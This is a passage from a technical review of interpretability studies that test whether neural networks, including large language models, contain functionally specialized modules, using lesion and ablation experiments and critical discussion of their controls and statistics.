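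Random pixels contain no sleeves or collars, so these clusters are unlikely to perform a sub-task that a person would recognize. This is strong evidence that clustered wiring can come from learning of any kind, including rote memorization. The extra clustering from dropout may be another side effect, if it comes from copies. The researchers didn't lesion the memorizing networks, which would show whether lesioning clusters formed by memorization also does more damage than lesioning random groups of neurons. If it does, a cluster's importance can't be a sign that its function is comprehensible.

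Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may be too coarse or too fine to match the real sub-tasks, and that the network's features may not be confined to particular neurons. They propose detecting sub-tasks automatically instead of specifying them in advance. The explanation based on cluster size is so far untested, and it is hard to refute because one can try another number of clusters after any failure. A fair test would fix a range of sizes beforehand and correct for the number tried.

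## Do groups chosen by function pass where groups chosen by wiring fail?

Hod and colleagues formed their clusters without looking at any task, and lesioning those clusters rarely harmed performance on particular classes more than others. Other studies first measure what each neuron contributes to different tasks, then group neurons with similar roles and lesion the groups. This approach has produced several clear double dissociations in trained networks, though it makes the test easier to pass.

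### Networks that learn 20 tasks

In the standard example, from 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another over time, on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys. Their main networks had 256 recurrent neurons. Each network received stimuli in two modalities (such as motion and colour) and a signal specifying the task, and responded by indicating a direction. In the Anti task, the correct response was to point away from a stimulus. In DM1, a decision task, it was to point towards the stronger of two stimuli.

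To find out which tasks a neuron took part in, the researchers varied the stimuli within each task and calculated the variance of the neuron's activity. A neuron that responds identically to every stimulus in a task has zero variance, so its activity carries no information about the stimulus. They then divided each neuron's variances by its highest one. A neuron with variances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on three tasks has the profile 1, 0.25, 0. They used k-means to group neurons with similar profiles.

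This gave about 15 groups in one network. The researchers lesioned each group by zeroing its outgoing weights, then retested the network on all 20 tasks. One group was specialized for Anti tasks, and two others were each specialized for decisions about one modality. Another group served both simple decisions and decisions that required remembering a stimulus over a delay, so some groups performed a step that several tasks share.

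The clearest result is a double dissociation between groups of individual neurons in a network that nobody had designed to be modular. The network performed two tasks with the same stimuli. In one it had to judge the first modality and ignore the second, and in the other it had to do the reverse. Some neurons varied mainly in the first task, some mainly in the second, and some equally in both. Lesioning the first group made the network fail the first task, and lesioning the second group made it fail the second task. Lesioning the group that varied equally in both impaired every decision task.

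Graph clustering might miss these sets partly because each one excited itself and strongly inhibited the other. A graph that keeps only the absolute values of the weights would have strong links both within and between the sets, so spectral clustering might merge them despite their different functions. Neurons in the same functional group can also have quite different connections because they prefer different stimuli. Clustering the weights of such a network with and without their signs would show how much of the functional grouping can be recovered from the wiring.

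Not every network forms such groups. Yang's team trained 256 networks with different designs, and the number of groups ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest that their method allowed. The activation function affected this number most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smoothed ReLU) had more than five groups. Only two groups formed in about 80% of the networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh that has no negative values. Neurons also had more mixed roles when a network learned the tasks one after another with a technique that protects weights learned earlier.

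*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, a 2024 paper by Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo, reports more detailed lesion tests on similar networks. It examines patterns in how a network's activity evolves, called motifs, that recur across tasks. Lesioning one group of neurons affected only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, it disrupted the network's activity during the response but left it largely unchanged during the stimulus. The group therefore performed a step within a task, which a single accuracy figure would not reveal.

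*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* adds the reverse of a lesion test, in which only one group stays active. It found that a group's role in the same task could differ considerably between input modalities. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) measures how many trials a lesioned network completes and how accurate it is on those trials, which distinguishes a network that chooses badly from one that no longer responds.

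### Faces and objects

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar division in convolutional networks, the type that Hod and colleagues mostly studied. Networks trained to recognize both faces and objects separated into two systems, one for each task. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the two tasks evidently require different features.

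This makes faces and objects a more promising pair than two ordinary ImageNet classes. Recognizing a person requires fine distinctions among images with the same basic layout. The contrast with Hod and colleagues' class-wise results may therefore come from the choice of tasks as well as the choice of neurons. Lesioning clusters chosen by wiring in a network trained on both faces and objects would help separate these explanations.

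### Six language models and 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose four domains that different brain networks support in humans:

- language (8 tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects);
- formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code);
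- physical reasoning (9 tasks, such as predicting whether an object floats);
- social reasoning (9 tasks, such as working out how someone feels).

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues scored every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers by a method called attribution patching:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

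The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would grow if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after a plural subject and 1 after a singular one, and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds equally to both prompts scores zero, and so does one that responds differently to them but doesn't affect the answer.

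For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

For two sets of 1,000 neurons, these figures mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Most of a task's top neurons differ even from those of another task in the same domain. If every neuron were equally likely to be chosen, two sets of this size would share only about one neuron, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

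Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, by assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activation. To test the neurons directly, Han and colleagues selected them with one task and ablated them on another. They ran the model on the second task's original prompt but set the selected neurons to their activations from that task's alternative prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

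On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results by domain, averaged over the models, are:

| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
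| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain. Ablating neurons chosen for a language task barely affects reasoning, and vice versa. Neurons chosen for other domains are a stricter control than random neurons, because each set contains neurons that matter for some task.

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

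The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. The 7.9 points did not differ significantly from the two figures for other domains (p = 0.074 and 0.146). In a separate table for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the first of these comparisons has p = 0.0009, although the effect is smaller. Han and colleagues describe the test the same way in both places, so it is unclear how strong the statistical evidence for a social group is.

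In all six models, ablating neurons from the same domain did 6 to 12 times as much damage as ablating neurons from other domains.

### Three ways to ablate the same neurons

Swapping in activations from the alternative prompt actively pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this with averaging and zeroing in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks, followed by the loss on other domains' tasks:

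| Domain of the neurons | Swapped | Averaged | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every ablation method, the neurons mattered at least 2.5 times as much for their own domain as for the others, but the size of the damage depended on the method. Averaging the neurons for a physical task lowered scores on other physical tasks by 1.8 points, compared with 14.9 for swapping.

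The headline loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects the harm these neurons can do when they carry the wrong information. The model loses far less when they carry no information, perhaps because the rest of the network compensates or because 0.1% of the neurons is only a small part of what a domain uses.

Ablating more neurons supports the second explanation, at least in part. Han and colleagues repeated the swaps in Qwen2.5-32B with different shares of the neurons:

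| Neurons ablated | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Damage to the same domain keeps growing, but damage to other domains grows faster. The most specialized neurons are at the top of the ranking, and many neurons further down serve several domains.

The tests of wiring clusters use spectral clustering, which assigns every neuron to some cluster, including neurons that serve everything or almost nothing. Han and colleagues can select one neuron in a thousand and leave the rest out. This difference is important because a network could contain a few highly specialized neurons for each domain and still fail a test that averages over clusters containing all its neurons. A fairer comparison would either let the wiring method leave most neurons unassigned or make the functional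 method assign them all.

They also give one example of the effect on free text, asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Setting the top 5% of language neurons to zero damaged the grammar but left the physics correct. Setting the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero left the text grammatical, but its conclusions were wrong. This is a double dissociation, but a single question can't show how reliable it is.

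### Is the result circular?

If researchers chose neurons for their effect on a task and then showed that the same task depends on them, the result would be circular. Even if all the neurons mattered equally, noise would rank some above others, and those neurons would appear to matter most when tested on the same examples.

Han and colleagues avoid this by never testing neurons on the task that selected them. If the neuron ranking for an addition task reflected only quirks of that task's examples, ablating the top-ranked neurons should not harm other formal tasks more than social ones. They found a large difference, so the rankings reflect more than such quirks.

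When damage carries over between tasks in a domain, how much that proves depends on how different the tasks are. The formal domain includes four addition tasks, with two or three numbers written in digits or in words. Damage that carries over among these shows that the model has neurons for addition, but not that it has a system for formal reasoning. Arithmetic and code share more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning do, but Han and colleagues don't report ablation figures for such pairs separately. A more demanding test would be to select neurons using arithmetic alone, ablate them, and measure the damage only on logic and code.

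Prompt format is another concern. Seven of the nine physical tasks but only three of the nine social tasks show the model two solved examples before the question, so neurons that handle this format could look like neurons for a domain. If format matters a lot, the three social tasks with solved examples should share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks. Han and colleagues could check this with the overlaps they already have.

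They tested whether similar wording could explain the groups. Clustering the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap gave an agreement of 0.78 with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clustering them by prompt similarity reached only 0.39 with the best of four text measures, which compared whole sentences. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. These checks make a purely verbal explanation unlikely, although they may not capture every effect of format or answer type.

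As another control, they measured overlap in GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters and cannot do most of the tasks. On reasoning tasks, it got both prompts in a pair right 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance, because it tended to prefer the same answer for both. On language tasks, it scored 77%. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05).

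Han and colleagues conclude that the separation of the reasoning domains depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. The GPT-2 result fits that view, but GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Han and colleagues describe its overlap effect as an order of magnitude weaker, yet their standardized figures are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. They also didn't ablate GPT-2's neurons. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better baseline, because it would have the same size and design but not the ability to solve the tasks.

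Groups chosen by function still have a more basic limit, because researchers can find only the functions they thought to test. Wiring clusters were attractive because they might reveal an unfamiliar network's parts before anyone knew what to look for. Han and colleagues show that neurons specialized by domain exist, but they don't show that anyone could find them without the 46 tasks.

### Specialized directions

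Even well-chosen groups of neurons can fail if each function lies in a direction that mixes several neurons, as in the invented eight-neuron network. Saha and colleagues tested for this kind of structure in trained networks by comparing three ways to divide a layer:

- **By neuron.** Each neuron goes into one part.
- **By rotation.** Each part is a set of perpendicular directions, and a direction can mix many neurons.
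- **By general linear map.** The directions can also meet at other angles, and the map can stretch some of them.

The third option, a general linear map, can separate signals whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose one neuron has the value x + 0.8y and another has the value 0.6y. The signal x lies along the first neuron's axis, and y lies about 37 degrees away from it. No rotation can give x and y an axis each, because a rotation keeps the axes perpendicular. A general linear map can divide the second value by 0.6 to get y, then subtract 0.8y from the first to get x. Setting x to zero and reversing the map leaves the neurons with values 0.8y and 0.6y, so y is preserved.

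Saha and colleagues trained each map to divide the network's activity into a part for task 1, a part for task 2 and a remainder. A simple readout had to be able to produce the right response to each task from that task's part alone. To lesion a part of a recurrent network, they applied the map at every time step, set the part to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue. If T₁ and T₂ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the two lesions target, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare, the double dissociation index is

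max(0, min(T₁, T₂) − max(C₁, C₂)).

The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects, so one very selective lesion can't make up for an unselective one. In networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, a linear map gave these average accuracies:

| Lesion | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
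| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The targeted losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy, so a perfect dissociation in this task would score only about 0.37. An index of 0.28 is therefore a much stronger result than it would be if scores could reach the nominal maximum of 1.

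The index also doesn't show the size of a failure, because it replaces every negative result with zero. A value of 0.00 could mean that the side effects equaled the intended ones or that they were far larger.

For their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained new networks on 11 tasks modelled on those of Yang's team. They tried to separate Anti from DM1, which require different computations. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons had at least three times as much variance in one of these tasks as in the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% did. The double dissociation indices were:

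| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, from task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a separate procedure trained to find a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Yet the rotation and the linear map both identified parts that the network needed much more for one task than for the other. Lesioning only neurons would have led to the wrong conclusion that the network used the same parts for both tasks.

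The general linear map did slightly worse than the rotation in the softplus networks, although every rotation is also a linear map. Training evidently doesn't always find the best division. A low index is weaker evidence than a high one, because training may have missed a better division.

### Which results rest on lesions?

All of these results come from recurrent networks, where Saha and colleagues lesioned the parts and measured performance. They also applied the three kinds of map to vision models, to separate an image's content from its artistic style, and to language models, to separate syntax from meaning. The abstract says these functions "dissociate under subspace ablation". But the methods describe a different test for the vision and language models, and the discussion lists lesions with behavioural measures as a next step.

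The researchers used retrieval to test how well the style and content parts were separated. For vision, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. They found an image's nearest neighbours in the style part and in the content part, then counted how many in each set had the same style as the image. A ratio of 1 between the two counts means no separation. They calculated a similar ratio for content.

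Two of the vision models have the same designs as networks that Hod and colleagues lesioned. In VGG-16, dividing by neuron gave ratios of 2.1 for style and 0.9 for content, while a general linear map gave 11.1 and 3.8. In ResNet-18, even the linear map gave only 1.1 and 1.2. So separate directions for content and style are easy to find in VGG-16 but not in ResNet-18.

In GPT-2 XL, dividing by neuron did not separate syntax from meaning on the strictest measure. When a linear map made the division instead, the meaning part retrieved only about 5% as many sentences with matching syntax as the syntax part did.

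Retrieval shows that information is present and separable, but not that the network uses the information in those directions. For example, Saha and colleagues found one direction in their motion-and-colour networks that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength and another that accounted for 76% of that in colour strength. Removing either direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network could evidently make its decisions without it.

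The vision and language results therefore count as feature-coherence tests. They are a reason to try lesioning directions in these models, but they don't yet show double dissociations.

### Could a flexible map separate anything?

A general linear map has a lot of freedom because it can stretch and tilt hundreds of directions, and the researchers train it to find parts that suit the two tasks. The published values of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the highest from any tested combination of settings, so luck may have inflated them.

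Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this. These are the indices for linear maps in tanh networks:

| What the map had to separate | Index |
|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.47 |
| DM1 and the same task with a delay | 0.00 |
| DM1 and the same task with a second modality to ignore | 0.00 |
| Motion and colour decisions | 0.26 |
| Motion and colour, with the correct answers shuffled in training | 0.01 |
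| Motion and colour, with random maps that stretch equally | 0.001 |

The random maps are an easy control to beat, because a random map in a 256-dimensional space would be unlikely to find a useful division even if an excellent one existed. The shuffled answers are a somewhat better control, because training on them can still produce a false separation. But they also remove any real task information from the training.

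The results for the overlapping tasks are much more convincing. The training procedure had real tasks, correct answers and the same freedom, and the table gives its best result across all settings, but it could not separate DM1 from either variant. In softplus networks, the highest index for these pairs was only about 0.05.

A network receives a separate signal for each task, so a map might produce a double dissociation just by isolating the two tasks' signals, leaving a shared computation intact. These pairs make that explanation less likely. If isolating the signals were easy, it should also have produced double dissociations for DM1 and its variants, which have separate signals too.

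The vision experiments include similar controls. Shuffling the content and style labels brought the retrieval ratios close to 1. The map also failed, as it should, when the researchers tried to separate an image's identity from its digit category, which is impossible because the identity determines the category.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the double dissociations, but they don't show that the exact values are reliable. The researchers report the spread over ten networks for motion and colour (0.26 ± 0.08) but give only single values for Anti and DM1. Choosing the settings on one set of networks and measuring the index on another would remove the advantage of picking the best result.

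### Are neurons the wrong unit?

The answer seems to depend on the network and on what counts as a neuron. Softplus networks had an index of 0.59 with individual neurons, and Yang's team found functional groups in most of their ReLU networks. Mixed neurons may still explain some of Hod and colleagues' negative results in image classifiers, which also use ReLU, but this isn't the obvious explanation given the evidence from recurrent networks.

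Han and colleagues found specialized neurons in language models, while Saha and colleagues found that dividing such models by neuron worked poorly. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Han and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where each neuron passes through its own activation function. Individual neurons are special there because a rotation would change what the layer computes. Saha and colleagues studied the vector that one layer passes to the next. Later weights can read any direction of that vector equally well, so little in training pushes functions to align with single coordinates. The two studies also used different tasks, and nobody has yet compared neurons and directions on the same 46 tasks.

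Directions would also be awkward for tests that start from the wiring, because these need a graph with definite connections between its nodes. In a linear network, one could rotate the activity, calculate the weights between the new directions and cluster the directions by those weights. In a tanh or ReLU network, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the effect of one rotated direction on another depends on the values of all the rest, and no fixed weight describes it. One could build a graph from the average effects over many inputs, but it would already contain information about what the network does.
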